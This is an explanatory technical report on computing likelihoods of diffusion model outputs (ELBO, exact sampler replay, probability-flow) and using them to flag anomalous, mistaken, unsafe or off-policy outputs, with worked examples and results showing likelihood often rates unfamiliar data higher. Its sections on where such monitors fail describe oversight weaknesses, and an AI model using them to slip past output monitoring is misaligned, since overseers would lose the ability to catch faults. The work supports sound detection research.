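# Using Likelihood and Score Signals to Flag Anomalous Outputs of Diffusion Models

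## What are non-autoregressive models, and what would count as an anomalous output?

Diffusion models produce an image, a passage of text or a sequence of robot actions by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over many small steps. They became the usual way of generating images some years ago, and since about 2024 they have worked well for text too. A diffusion model learns a probability distribution over its data, so it can also be used to compute numbers about a finished item, such as an estimate of how probable the item is under the model. This estimate seems like a ready-made way to flag anomalies, since a low value may mean that something is wrong.

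Most chatbots generate text autoregressively. A network takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that an early mistake also stays in the text, because the procedure never goes back to it. A non-autoregressive model does not produce its output strictly one token after another. Diffusion models are the main kind, and the computation they need depends on the number of refinement steps, which can be far smaller than the number of tokens.

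### Adding noise to an image and removing it

Every diffusion model has a forward process, which turns data into noise, and a reverse process, which turns noise back into data. For images the noise is Gaussian, meaning that each pixel receives a random number from a bell curve. Take one pixel of a photograph of a cat, with brightness 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. At noise level *t* the forward process computes

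xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε

where x₀ is the original brightness and ε is the random draw. The weight aₜ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as *t* rises, and bₜ climbs from 0 to nearly 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a draw of −1, the pixel goes to 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so a light pixel has become a dark one. Every other pixel gets its own draw, and by the last step nothing of the cat remains.

Adding noise requires no learning. The learned part is the denoiser, a network that takes a noised image and estimates the clean one. In training, the software picks a photograph and a random noise level, adds the noise, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the original.

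To generate a picture, the software samples pure noise and runs the denoiser on it. The first guess is a blur, because almost any picture could lie under that much noise and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average over all of them. So the sampler moves only a small part of the way towards the guess, often adds a little fresh noise, and runs the denoiser again at a slightly lower noise level. Large shapes form early in this process, and fine details such as fur appear last. The full record of intermediate images and guesses is called the denoising trajectory. A diffusion model for robots can generate joint positions or movements in the same way.

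### Filling in a masked sentence

Gaussian noise has no obvious meaning for words, since there is nothing halfway between two words. The common solution is masking. The forward process replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability *t*, so at *t* = 1 the whole text is masked. The denoiser takes a partly masked text and outputs, for every masked position at once, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Training masks a random share of the tokens in real text and trains the network to give high probability to the original tokens. As Kuleshov and colleagues note, this is close to how Google trained its older language model BERT, except that the share of masked tokens varies at random, which makes it possible to generate text from scratch.

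Suppose a user asks what Maria does at the harbour, and the model has five blanks for its answer. Each word counts as one token, and the sampler fills the two blanks where the denoiser is most confident. The probabilities here are invented.

| Pass | Text going in | Denoiser's top guess at each blank | Filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ | She 0.95, sells 0.60, fish 0.85, on 0.40, Fridays 0.30 | She, fish |
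| 2 | She □ fish □ □ | sells 0.90, on 0.65, Fridays 0.35 | sells, on |
| 3 | She sells fish on □ | Fridays 0.55 | Fridays |

The sampler produces "She sells fish on Fridays" in three passes, while an autoregressive model would need five. The probability of "sells" rose from 0.60 to 0.90 once "She" and "fish" were in place, so a word's probability depends on when the sampler fills it in.

The unmasking rule determines which blanks the model fills on each pass. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) lists five rules in use. One goes from left to right, another picks the most confident positions, as above, and a third prefers positions with a wide gap between the best and second-best token. The remaining two fill every position above a confidence threshold, but one of them also requires that the prediction has barely changed since the previous pass. The choice of rule affects speed, and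 *DUEL* shows that the same trained network also yields a different probability distribution over texts under each rule.

Filling several blanks in one pass can produce ungrammatical text, because the sampler draws each word independently. Suppose the denoiser gives "She" and "They" 0.5 each at the first blank, and "sells" and "sell" 0.5 each at the second. If the sampler fills both in the same pass, all four combinations have probability 0.25, and half of them are ungrammatical. Kuleshov and colleagues use "she sell" as their example of this error. "She sell" is exactly as probable in that pass as "She sells", so the probabilities from that pass don't reveal the mistake.

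Plain masked diffusion cannot repair it either, because a filled position stays filled. Some samplers remask a few finished tokens and have the denoiser predict them again. The survey reports MAUVE scores, which measure how closely generated text resembles human text (higher is better). Remasking scored 0.40 with 1,024 steps and 0.66 with 4,096, compared with 0.04 for plain masked diffusion and 0.76 for an autoregressive model.

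### Random words in place of masks

In uniform-noise diffusion (the survey's term is uniform-state), the forward process replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of a mask symbol, so a half-noised version of the sentence might read "She lantern fish on seventeen". The replaced words aren't marked, so the denoiser must identify them from their neighbours, and any word can change at any step.

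DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, works this way, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes its sampler. Generation starts from 256 random tokens. At each step, the denoiser gives a probability distribution over tokens for every position, and the sampler computes each distribution's entropy, a measure of spread that is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. The sampler accepts tokens in order of increasing entropy until a fixed budget runs out, then replaces the rest with new random tokens. It stops when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous step, or after 48 steps. On average, it takes about 12 steps.

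A third route treats text more like an image. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) describes Sigma, a pair of models with 3 and 8 billion parameters that add Gaussian noise to token embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. The DiffusionGemma report raises doubts about earlier designs of this kind, partly because rounding the final numbers to the nearest word means the likelihood bounds are no longer exact. This matters for anyone using those bounds to flag anomalous outputs.

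### Diffusion language models in late 2026

Text diffusion has moved from small research models to commercial products in about two years. The table lists the main systems. A parameter is one adjustable number in the network.

| System | Maker | Date | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0-flash | Ant Group and university partners | December 2025 (report) | 100 billion | open |
| Mercury 2 | Inception | 24 February 2026 | not published | closed |
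| DiffusionGemma | Google DeepMind | 10 June 2026 | 25.2 billion | open |
| LLaDA2.2-flash | Ant Group | 27 July 2026 | 100 billion, without embeddings | open |
| Mercury 3 | Inception | 19 October 2026 | not published | closed |

Two of these began as autoregressive models. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) treated an ordinary language model as a diffusion model that denoises blocks of one token. They raised the block size in stages to 4,096 tokens, trained at that size on a large body of text, and then reduced it again, for example to 32. A smaller version has 16 billion parameters. LLaDA2.0's successor, described in inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash*, can also insert and delete tokens while decoding. Yicai's *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2* (2026), a Chinese business news item, gives the successor's release date.

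Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma from its Gemma 4 model. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced it in June, and the technical report followed in August. The model uses only about 3.8 billion of its parameters for any one token and writes roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single NVIDIA H100 chip.

Inception, which sells diffusion language models, released Mercury 2 in February. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) gives its speed as 1,009 tokens per second, compared with 89 for the autoregressive Claude Haiku 4.5. Mercury 3 has since replaced it as the company's flagship. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, Mercury 3 is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury and runs at 1,068 tokens per second. Inception compares it with other companies' small, fast models, which is consistent with the survey's view that nobody has yet trained a text diffusion model at the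 scale of the leading autoregressive ones.

The LLaDA2 models and DiffusionGemma are only partly non-autoregressive. They generate blocks from left to right, using diffusion to denoise each block and freezing it before starting the next. The last column of the table also matters for detection, because anyone can run an open model's denoiser on any text and read the probabilities. With Mercury, only Inception and those it gives access to can do this.

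### Detection scores, thresholds and AUROC

An anomaly detector assigns each item a number, called a detection score, and flags every item whose score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of anomalous items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal items that it flags.

For example, a detector might give four anomalous outputs scores of 4, 6, 8 and 9, and five normal outputs scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. If it flags scores above 5, it catches three of the four anomalies (a true positive rate of 75%) and wrongly flags one of the five normal outputs (a false positive rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 7 removes the false alarm but misses another anomaly, lowering the true positive rate to 50%.

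When researchers want a single number that does not depend on the threshold, they usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random anomalous item above a random normal one, so on a small set one can compute it by counting pairs. Four anomalous and five normal items make 20 pairs. The anomaly at 4 scores higher than three normal items, the one at 6 scores higher than four, and those at 8 and 9 score higher than all five. The anomaly therefore ranks higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank normal items above anomalous ones.

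A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are anomalous, and the detector has the example's true positive rate of 75% and false positive rate of 20%. It catches 75 anomalies but also flags 19,980 normal outputs, so only about one flag in 267 is a real anomaly. When anomalies are rare, the false positive rate at the chosen threshold matters more than the average over all thresholds.

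### Four meanings of "anomalous"

All of this assumes that someone has decided which items are anomalous, and the literature uses the word for at least four different things.

The oldest use concerns unfamiliar input. Suppose a hospital trains a diffusion model on chest X-rays, and someone uploads an X-ray of a knee. The model then evaluates an image it did not generate. Researchers call the knee X-ray out-of-distribution (OOD), while a new chest X-ray from the same source as the training images is in-distribution.

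A mistaken output is wrong by the standard of the task, such as a false date in a biography, a hand with six fingers, or a robot arm that closes beside the cup. The DiffusionGemma report describes a model that, after the first stage of training and with a limit of 48 steps, would begin a science question with sound reasoning and then fall into repeating the same tokens. Its entropy then dropped sharply, which triggered the early stop. A detector that looked only for low confidence would have missed this fault, because the model's confidence in the worthless text was very high. A second stage of training largely fixed the problem.

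An output is unsafe if its content breaks the rules set for the system, however probable the output is. For example, clear, accurate instructions for making a nerve agent are unsafe, but they can still be probable because fluent instructions are a natural continuation of a request for them. Liu and colleagues monitor diffusion language models for harmful requests with classifiers trained on safety-labeled examples, so the definition of "unsafe" comes from people rather than from the model's probabilities.

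In reinforcement learning, a policy is the procedure a system uses to choose its actions. An off-policy output is one that the intended model did not produce using its intended sampling procedure. For example, a customer might pay for the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0 and receive answers from the 16-billion-parameter version. Those answers would be off-policy even if they were correct and harmless. Output from the right network with the wrong unmasking rule is also off-policy, because each rule gives its own distribution. Kuleshov and colleagues use the term in a related sense for training, where the denoiser learns from artificially noised data instead of the states it will encounter during generation. Some writers also use "off-policy" loosely for content that violates a company's usage policy, which this report calls "unsafe" regardless of its origin.

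### Low probability as an alarm

The idea to be tested is that a generative model should assign low probability to items unlike its training data. Training raises the probability of items like the training data, and because the probabilities of all possible items must add up to one, this lowers the probability of others. A detector could use the negative log-probability as its score and set the threshold so that, say, 1% of known normal items exceed it. This method is appealing largely because it needs no examples of anomalies, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

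Researchers usually can't compute the exact probability a diffusion model assigns to an output, so they use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood. Also, the requirement that probabilities add up to one doesn't guarantee that any particular strange item gets a low probability. Earlier generative models often gave unfamiliar images higher likelihood than familiar ones.

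How much the gap matters depends on the kind of anomaly. The alarm catches unfamiliar input only if unfamiliarity lowers the probability the model assigns. It catches mistakes only if they are less probable than correct answers, which the repeating loops were not. It catches harmful text only if such text is rare in the model's distribution even after a request for it. And it catches a substituted model only if that model writes things the intended one seldom writes, which is unlikely if the two come from the same family and learned from much the same data.

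## How is the likelihood of a diffusion model's output computed, and how accurate is it?

An autoregressive model computes the exact probability of a text in one run of the network, by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model could have filled in the same text in many orders, and each order has its own product of probabilities. Five tokens allow 120 orders and twenty allow more than 2 × 10¹⁸, so researchers don't add up the probabilities for every order. They either compute a bound on the total or fix one order and compute the probability under it, and the two methods can give quite different numbers for the same text.

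### A lower bound from random orders

Take a masked model that fills one blank at a time and picks the blank at random. Let L be the number of tokens, σ an order of filling them in, and p(x | σ) the product of the probabilities that the denoiser gives to the tokens of text x along that order. All L! orders are equally likely, so

p(x) = (1/L!) Σ p(x | σ), summed over all orders σ.

The ELBO comes from Jensen's inequality, which for logarithms states that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. Applied to the sum above, it gives

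log p(x) ≥ (1/L!) Σ log p(x | σ) = ELBO.

The ELBO is the average log-likelihood over random unmasking orders. Turok and colleagues show that it equals the true log-likelihood only if every order gives the text the same probability.

A text of two tokens, "New York", shows how large the difference can be. The probabilities are invented and the logs are natural logs.

| Order | First token | Second token | Product | Log |
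|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New", then "York" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | −2.41 |
| "York", then "New" | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 | −4.14 |

The ELBO is the average of the two logs, −3.27. The exact log-likelihood under a random order is the log of the average product, ln 0.053 = −2.94. A sampler that always starts with "New" produces the text with probability 0.09, a log-likelihood of −2.41. For that sampler, the ELBO is too low by 0.86, of which 0.33 comes from Jensen's inequality and 0.53 from assuming a random order.

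The ELBO is only guaranteed to be a lower bound for a sampler that fills in the blanks in random order. For a sampler that always starts with "York", the exact value is −4.14, which is below the ELBO.

In a consistent probability distribution, the two products would be equal, since both would be the probability of "New York". They differ here because the denoiser's four predictions are inconsistent with each other. A perfect denoiser's predictions would be consistent, and its ELBO would be exact.

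In practice the software works with random masks instead of whole orders. It picks a masking level t uniformly between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability t, runs the denoiser once and computes

(1/t) × Σ log p(true token | unmasked tokens), summed over the masked positions.

The average of this quantity over all levels and masks is again the ELBO. The negative ELBO is a weighted cross-entropy, the same loss that trains the model. To score an answer to a prompt, the software masks only the answer.

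The factor 1/t corrects for the number of masked tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, a masking level of t = 0.1 masks about ten tokens, and the factor multiplies the sum of their log-probabilities by 10. At t = 0.8, about eighty tokens are masked and the factor is 1.25. *DiffScore* (2026) notes that this evens out the contribution per token across levels. In the "New York" example, both tokens are masked with probability t², and each is masked alone with probability t(1 − t). Multiplying these probabilities by 1/t and integrating over t gives each of the four predictions a weight of one half. The result is ½(ln 0.10 + ln 0.02 + ln 0.80 + ln 0.90) = −3.27, as before.

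### The same calculation for images

For images and robot actions, the bound is a weighted sum of denoising errors. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues derived it in *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021). In the notation used earlier, where the noised image is xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε and x̂ is the denoiser's estimate of the clean image,

−log p(x₀) ≤ ½ ∫ w(t) · E‖x₀ − x̂(xₜ)‖² dt + C.

The weight w(t) is the rate at which the signal-to-noise ratio aₜ²/bₜ² falls as t rises. C is the sum of two terms, one from each end of the process, and both are usually small for ordinary digital images. To estimate the bound, the software adds noise to the image at several levels, runs the denoiser, and sums the weighted squared errors.

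The weights are very uneven. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 99 when bₜ is 0.1 and about 0.56 when bₜ is 0.8, as in the earlier pixel example. Most of the fall in this ratio happens at low noise, so small errors in fine texture count heavily, while large errors under strong noise count for little.

Many training losses leave these weights out. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* that the image model DDPM used such a simplified loss, and that a later method for text similarly dropped the 1/t factor. A detector that reuses one of these losses measures denoising error, but the result does not bound the likelihood.

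*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song et al., 2021) describes a second method for continuous data, which gives a likelihood instead of a bound. It uses the score, which is the gradient of the log density. At noise level t, the score can be computed from the denoiser's estimate x̂ as (aₜx̂ − xₜ)/bₜ². If the noised pixel xₜ is −0.5 and the estimate x̂ is 0.5, the score is (0.3 + 0.5)/0.64 = 1.25, so the density rises towards brighter values.

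With the score in hand, one can replace the random noising process by a smooth, deterministic flow that has the same distribution at every noise level. The flow moves each image along one path to one point in the noise, and the density follows from

log p(x₀) = log p(x₁) + ∫ ∇·v(xₜ, t) dt,

where x₁ is the end point in the noise, v is the velocity of the flow, and ∇·v measures how fast the flow spreads nearby points apart. In one dimension, suppose the noise density at the end point is 0.3 and the flow has stretched the neighbourhood of the starting point to twice its width. The density at the start was then 0.6.

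This "probability-flow" likelihood has no Jensen gap, but it has other sources of error. A solver follows the path in finite steps, so its result is approximate. The spreading term is a sum of one derivative per pixel value, almost 200,000 for a 256 by 256 colour image, so the software normally estimates it with random vectors. The likelihood is computed for the deterministic sampler, and if the network is imperfect, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step draws from a somewhat different distribution.

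### How noisy is the estimate?

A long text has too many possible mask patterns to compute the ELBO exactly, so the software estimates it from a few patterns drawn at random. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) describes the usual method as a double Monte Carlo estimate, which samples masking levels and then samples masks at each level. The estimates are right on average, but a single one can be far off.

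Ou and colleagues give a less noisy version of the estimator, which draws the number of masked tokens instead of a masking level and multiplies the sum by L divided by that number. For "New York", masking both tokens gives ln 0.10 + ln 0.02 = −6.21. Masking one gives twice ln 0.80 or twice ln 0.90, which is −0.45 or −0.21. The expected value is −3.27, but no single draw is close to it. Nearly all the noise comes from the choice of how many tokens to mask, so running the denoiser once with one mask and once with two, then averaging, gives −3.33 or −3.21.

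In *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real text. They separated the two sources of randomness on 1,000 web passages, and most of the variance came from the sampled masking level. The loss also rose smoothly with the masking level, and the curve had a similar shape for many passages. The ELBO is the area under this curve, so they estimated it by quadrature, a standard numerical method that takes a weighted sum of the loss at a few fixed levels.

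To test this, they estimated the ELBO of 1,000 passages 16 times each and compared the results with a reference value from 1,024 random draws. Fixed levels gave smaller error and variance, and two or three levels gave most of the gain. However, they tested only ordinary web text. Garbled or unfamiliar text might follow a differently shaped curve, and two or three points could miss the difference.

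Samuel and Charpentier (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Dual-Objective Language Models*. They trained 50 language models of 470 million parameters each and used them to score candidate answers to test questions. They too replaced random levels with evenly spaced ones, but still needed at least 256 evaluations for an accurate estimate. The studies' different purposes probably explain part of the difference. Rojas and colleagues wanted a training signal, where errors partly cancel over many texts, while Samuel and Charpentier had to choose between answers whose likelihoods may be close. A detector is closer to the second case because it must judge one output at a time.

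Turok and colleagues measured how the noise affects such choices. They tested LLaDA-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter masked model and a predecessor of LLaDA2.0. It answered multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest estimated ELBO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of their six tests: HellaSwag, in which the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, and the reading section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

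| Random draws per option | HellaSwag | LSAT reading |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| 8 | 63.2 | 27.1 |
| 32 | 69.1 | 43.9 |
| 64 | 70.3 | 52.0 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 55.4 |

With one draw, the model did no better than guessing on the LSAT questions. Its HellaSwag score had nearly levelled off by 32 draws, but its LSAT score was still rising at 128.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs of the network. They also prove that, for a fixed number of draws, the variance is smallest when each draw has its own masking level instead of several masks sharing one. When comparing two models on the same text, they use the same masking levels and masks for both. A mask pattern that happens to hide the hard words lowers both estimates, so much of the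 error cancels in the difference. With eight draws per ELBO, the estimates were accurate enough to train LLaDA 1.5 on 350,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Samuel and Charpentier replaced random masks with a pseudo log-likelihood for their main tests. In its basic form, this method masks one token at a time, leaves all the others visible, and adds up the log-probabilities of the masked tokens. It was more than ten times faster and picked the right answer more often, though they tried two mask widths and kept the better one for each task, which slightly inflates its results. But the sum is not the log-probability of the text. For "New York" it would be ln 0.80 + ln 0.90 = −0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72, while the random-order sampler produces the text with probability 0.053. The sum is high when words strongly predict each other, even if the phrase is rare.

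### How far is the bound from the likelihood?

More draws remove the noise but not the bias, which is the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. An upper bound would show how large this gap can be, and *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) derives one for reinforcement learning, where training should make bad answers less likely. Reducing the ELBO doesn't guarantee this, because the ELBO is only a lower bound and the likelihood may not fall with it. Detectors have the same problem, since a low ELBO doesn't prove that the likelihood is low, but a low upper bound would.

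The upper bound raises each token's probability to a power β before averaging over masks. When β is at least the number of tokens, the formula needs no correction term. For "New York" with β = 2, the average for "New" is (0.10² + 0.80²)/2 = 0.325 and for "York" it is (0.02² + 0.90²)/2 = 0.405. The upper bound is therefore ½(ln 0.325 + ln 0.405) = −1.01. The ELBO gives a lower bound of −3.27, and the true log-likelihood is −2.94.

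That range is wide for two tokens, and the problem gets worse with length. A text of 256 tokens would need a power of at least 256, and the average would then depend almost entirely on the masks under which each token was easiest to guess. Smaller powers require an added constant, which depends on the length of the text and the number of steps but not on the network. Wang and colleagues use powers between 1 and 2 and drop the constant because it doesn't affect training. Without the constant, the result is not guaranteed to be above the likelihood. Estimating the result from a few masks adds further bias, because the log is taken after averaging.

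The method works well for training. Average accuracy on Sudoku puzzles was 82.4% when Wang and colleagues used the ELBO for penalised answers, 86.1% when they used the upper bound, and 90.0% when they used a mixture of the two. But the method doesn't give a tight, guaranteed interval for the likelihood of a single text.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap is large enough to matter. Zhu and colleagues, citing earlier work, call the bias of the ELBO negligible for a well-trained model with very small denoising steps. Ou and colleagues also call the bound tight in practice, but Turok and colleagues call it loose. They add that it describes a sampler that fills blanks in random order, which hardly anyone runs, because large masked models start with the blanks where their predictions are most confident.

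Much of the support for the first view comes from training. Ou and colleagues show that reinforcement learning on Sudoku succeeds with the ELBO of the whole answer but fails with a cruder approximation that predicts every token from a fully masked answer. This is good evidence that the ELBO moves in the right direction as a model improves, but weaker evidence that it ranks two different texts correctly, which a detector needs it to do.

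### Replaying the sampler

*DUEL* tackles the bias directly. If the unmasking rule is deterministic, it could have produced a given text in only one order, because every other order would disagree with the rule at some step. The sum over orders then has a single term, and the software can find it by replaying the generation:

1. Start with every position masked and run the denoiser.
2. Let the unmasking rule choose which blanks to fill, exactly as in generation.
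3. Record the probability of the true token at each chosen blank, and write the true tokens in.
4. Repeat until no blanks remain, then add up the logs.

For the earlier example, "She sells fish on Fridays", the five recorded probabilities are 0.95, 0.85, 0.90, 0.65 and 0.55. Their product is 0.26, which gives a log-likelihood of −1.35. The first two passes are identical for "She sells fish on Mondays". If the denoiser gives "Mondays" a probability of 0.02 in the last pass, the product is 0.009 and the log-likelihood is −4.66. The calculation uses no random draws, so the same text always gets the same log-likelihood.

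Turok and colleagues compared the two methods by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token (lower means the model assigns the text a higher probability). The MDLM in the table is a small research model with 110 million parameters. All the replays fill one token per pass, at the blank with the most confident prediction within a block.

| Model | Test text | ELBO | Exact replay |
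|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Wikitext | 15.29 | 14.50 |
| LLaDA-8B | Lambada | 39.04 | 36.00 |
| LLaDA-8B | AG News | 85.17 | 78.91 |
| MDLM | OpenWebText | 22.98 | 21.86 |
| MDLM | Lambada | 48.29 | 48.42 |

The Wikitext difference is only about 0.05 per token in log-likelihood, but over a text of 500 tokens it adds up to about 27, a factor of several hundred billion in probability. The last row is the real counterpart of the sampler that starts with "York". It is the only one of 21 comparisons on unfamiliar collections, all with small models, in which the replay gave the worse perplexity.

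When a sampler fills several blanks per pass, the ELBO can be wrong by much more and in the other direction. For another small model, the ELBO gave a perplexity of at most 23.5 for every sampler. Exact replay gave 21 to 22 with one token per pass, but between 141 and 240 with about eight tokens per pass, depending on the sampling rule. Fast samplers make many errors like "she sell", so they seldom produce coherent text, and the ELBO does not reflect this.

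The multiple-choice tests suggest that the bias varies between items. This matters for a detector because a constant bias would leave the ranking of items unchanged. Replacing the ELBO with exact replay raised LLaDA-8B's average accuracy over six tests from 54.3% to 56.8% under the most-confident-first rule, and to 58.5% under left-to-right filling. Accuracy rose on all six tests, most on the LSAT reading questions (from 55.4% to 65.1%) and by less than one point on HellaSwag. The average AUROC for telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones also rose, from 0.60 to 0.63 under the first rule and 0.64 under the second.

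Part of this gain probably reflects leftover noise in the ELBO estimates rather than bias, since the ELBO scores on the LSAT questions were still rising between 64 and 128 draws. Left-to-right filling also did better than the confidence rule that LLaDA normally uses, which is odd if the best likelihood is that of the sampler in use. The exact probability of producing a text may not be the most useful number for judging it.

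The time a replay takes depends on the length of the text and on whether the text is scored during generation. Each pass is one run of the network, so an answer of 18 to 29 tokens takes fewer runs than an ELBO with 128 draws, and the replay was 1.2 to 4.5 times faster on these tests. For texts of 1,024 tokens, a replay with MDLM took 11.2 seconds, about 1,300 times as long as an ELBO with one draw, which took 0.0085 seconds. One draw per text is fine for averaging over a whole collection but much too noisy for judging a single text. The replay would need about eight times as many runs as an ELBO with 128 draws. If the operator scores the model's output during generation, the replay adds almost no computation, because the sampler has already computed all the probabilities and only has to store them.

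The method doesn't cover rules that choose positions at random or samplers that remask finished tokens, because these can produce the same text in many ways. It also ignores adjustments to the token probabilities, such as the common practice of excluding very unlikely tokens, so the replay gives the likelihood under the unadjusted model.

### Scoring a single output

A detector has to score each output individually, so noise in the ELBO estimate lowers its accuracy. Suppose the true ELBOs of normal and anomalous outputs follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, with means 2 apart. A detector that knew the true values would have an AUROC of 0.92. If a single draw adds random error with a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC falls to 0.74. Averaging 16 draws reduces the error's standard deviation to 0.5 and raises the AUROC to 0.90. Anyone who reports that likelihood fails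 as a detection score should therefore state how many draws they averaged for each estimate.

The total log-likelihood also depends on a text's length, because it is a sum over tokens. At an average of −2.5 per token, a 100-token text scores −250 and a 400-token text scores −1,000, so a fixed threshold on the total would mostly flag long texts. Ou and colleagues had the same problem when comparing two versions of a model. The difference between their ELBOs grew roughly in proportion to length, and converting it to a probability ratio gave extremely large or small numbers. They divided the difference by the number of tokens, which made training stable.

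Dividing by length makes local faults harder to detect because it dilutes their effect on the score. If one token has a log-probability of −12 and the rest average −2, that token lowers the mean by 0.5 in a text of 20 tokens but by only 0.025 in a text of 400. A single wrong date in a long biography could easily go undetected.

No single way of normalising the log-likelihood suits every purpose. Samuel and Charpentier use the unnormalised total log-likelihood for pairs of sentences that test grammar, divide it by the number of characters for five other tests, and subtract the log-likelihood of the answer without the question for three more. The choice of normalisation can matter more than the difference between the ELBO and exact replay. Turok and colleagues note that dividing by length changes the published HellaSwag accuracy of LLaMA-2, an autoregressive model, by about 19 points.

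Ou and colleagues warn that each token's share of the ELBO, which one might use to avoid the dilution, has no formal meaning as a probability, because only the total is a bound. Training on the shares separately was also unstable. The terms of an exact replay are proper conditional probabilities, but each depends on when the rule filled that blank.

The masks should also match the way the model generates. LLaDA-8B usually generates text one block at a time, with earlier blocks complete and later ones fully masked. Masking tokens at random across the whole text creates inputs that never occur during generation. Wang and colleagues pick one block, mask tokens at random inside it, leave the earlier blocks almost intact and mask all the later ones. With the upper bound, this masking raised accuracy after training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from 45.4% to 69.3%, but it made no difference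 on the mathematics test MATH500.

The masked-text formulas don't apply to some current models. DiffusionGemma, a uniform-noise model, has no masked positions to sum over and wasn't trained to fill in masks. Kuleshov and colleagues note that such models have their own ELBO, which must be estimated with random replacements instead. Exact replay isn't available for them either, because the sampler can change any token several times. LLaDA2.2 has the same problem when it inserts and deletes tokens during decoding. An operator must base a likelihood alarm for any of these models on the noise process the model was trained on, and the accuracy figures for LLaDA-8B don't apply to it.

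## Why do generative models often give higher likelihood to unfamiliar data?

Researchers found the main problem with likelihood alarms before diffusion models were widely used. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a collection of house-number images that the models had never seen. The models gave the SVHN images higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images, even those in the training set.

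### House numbers and photographs

Most of these experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow uses an invertible function to map each image to a point in Gaussian noise, so it can compute the density of any image, much as the probability-flow method does for diffusion models. The table reports bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. FashionMNIST contains small grey pictures of clothes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

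| Glow trained on | New images from | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value between photographs and house numbers adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole histogram for house numbers is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers could not have caused the gap.

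The same result appeared with PixelCNN, which generates an image one pixel at a time, and with a variational autoencoder, which has an ELBO as diffusion models do. Glow also gave higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN after training on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. After training on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, it gave much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing, and stopping the training early would not have helped, since the house numbers had higher likelihood throughout training.

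But the effect goes only one way. A Glow model trained on house numbers does not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

### The same result in diffusion models

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024), Heng, Thiery and Soh repeated the test with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Their histograms showed that the photographs generally had higher negative ELBOs than the house numbers, meaning lower likelihood. As a detection score, the negative ELBO had an AUROC of 0.091, so it ranked the photograph as more anomalous in about 91% of pairs of one photograph and one house number.

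The table shows their results for several pairs of collections. The last column comes from Kim and Yoon's *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) and gives results for a residual flow, a newer model related to Glow.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, diffusion model | AUROC, residual flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.016 |
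| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.574 | 0.635 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.582 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |

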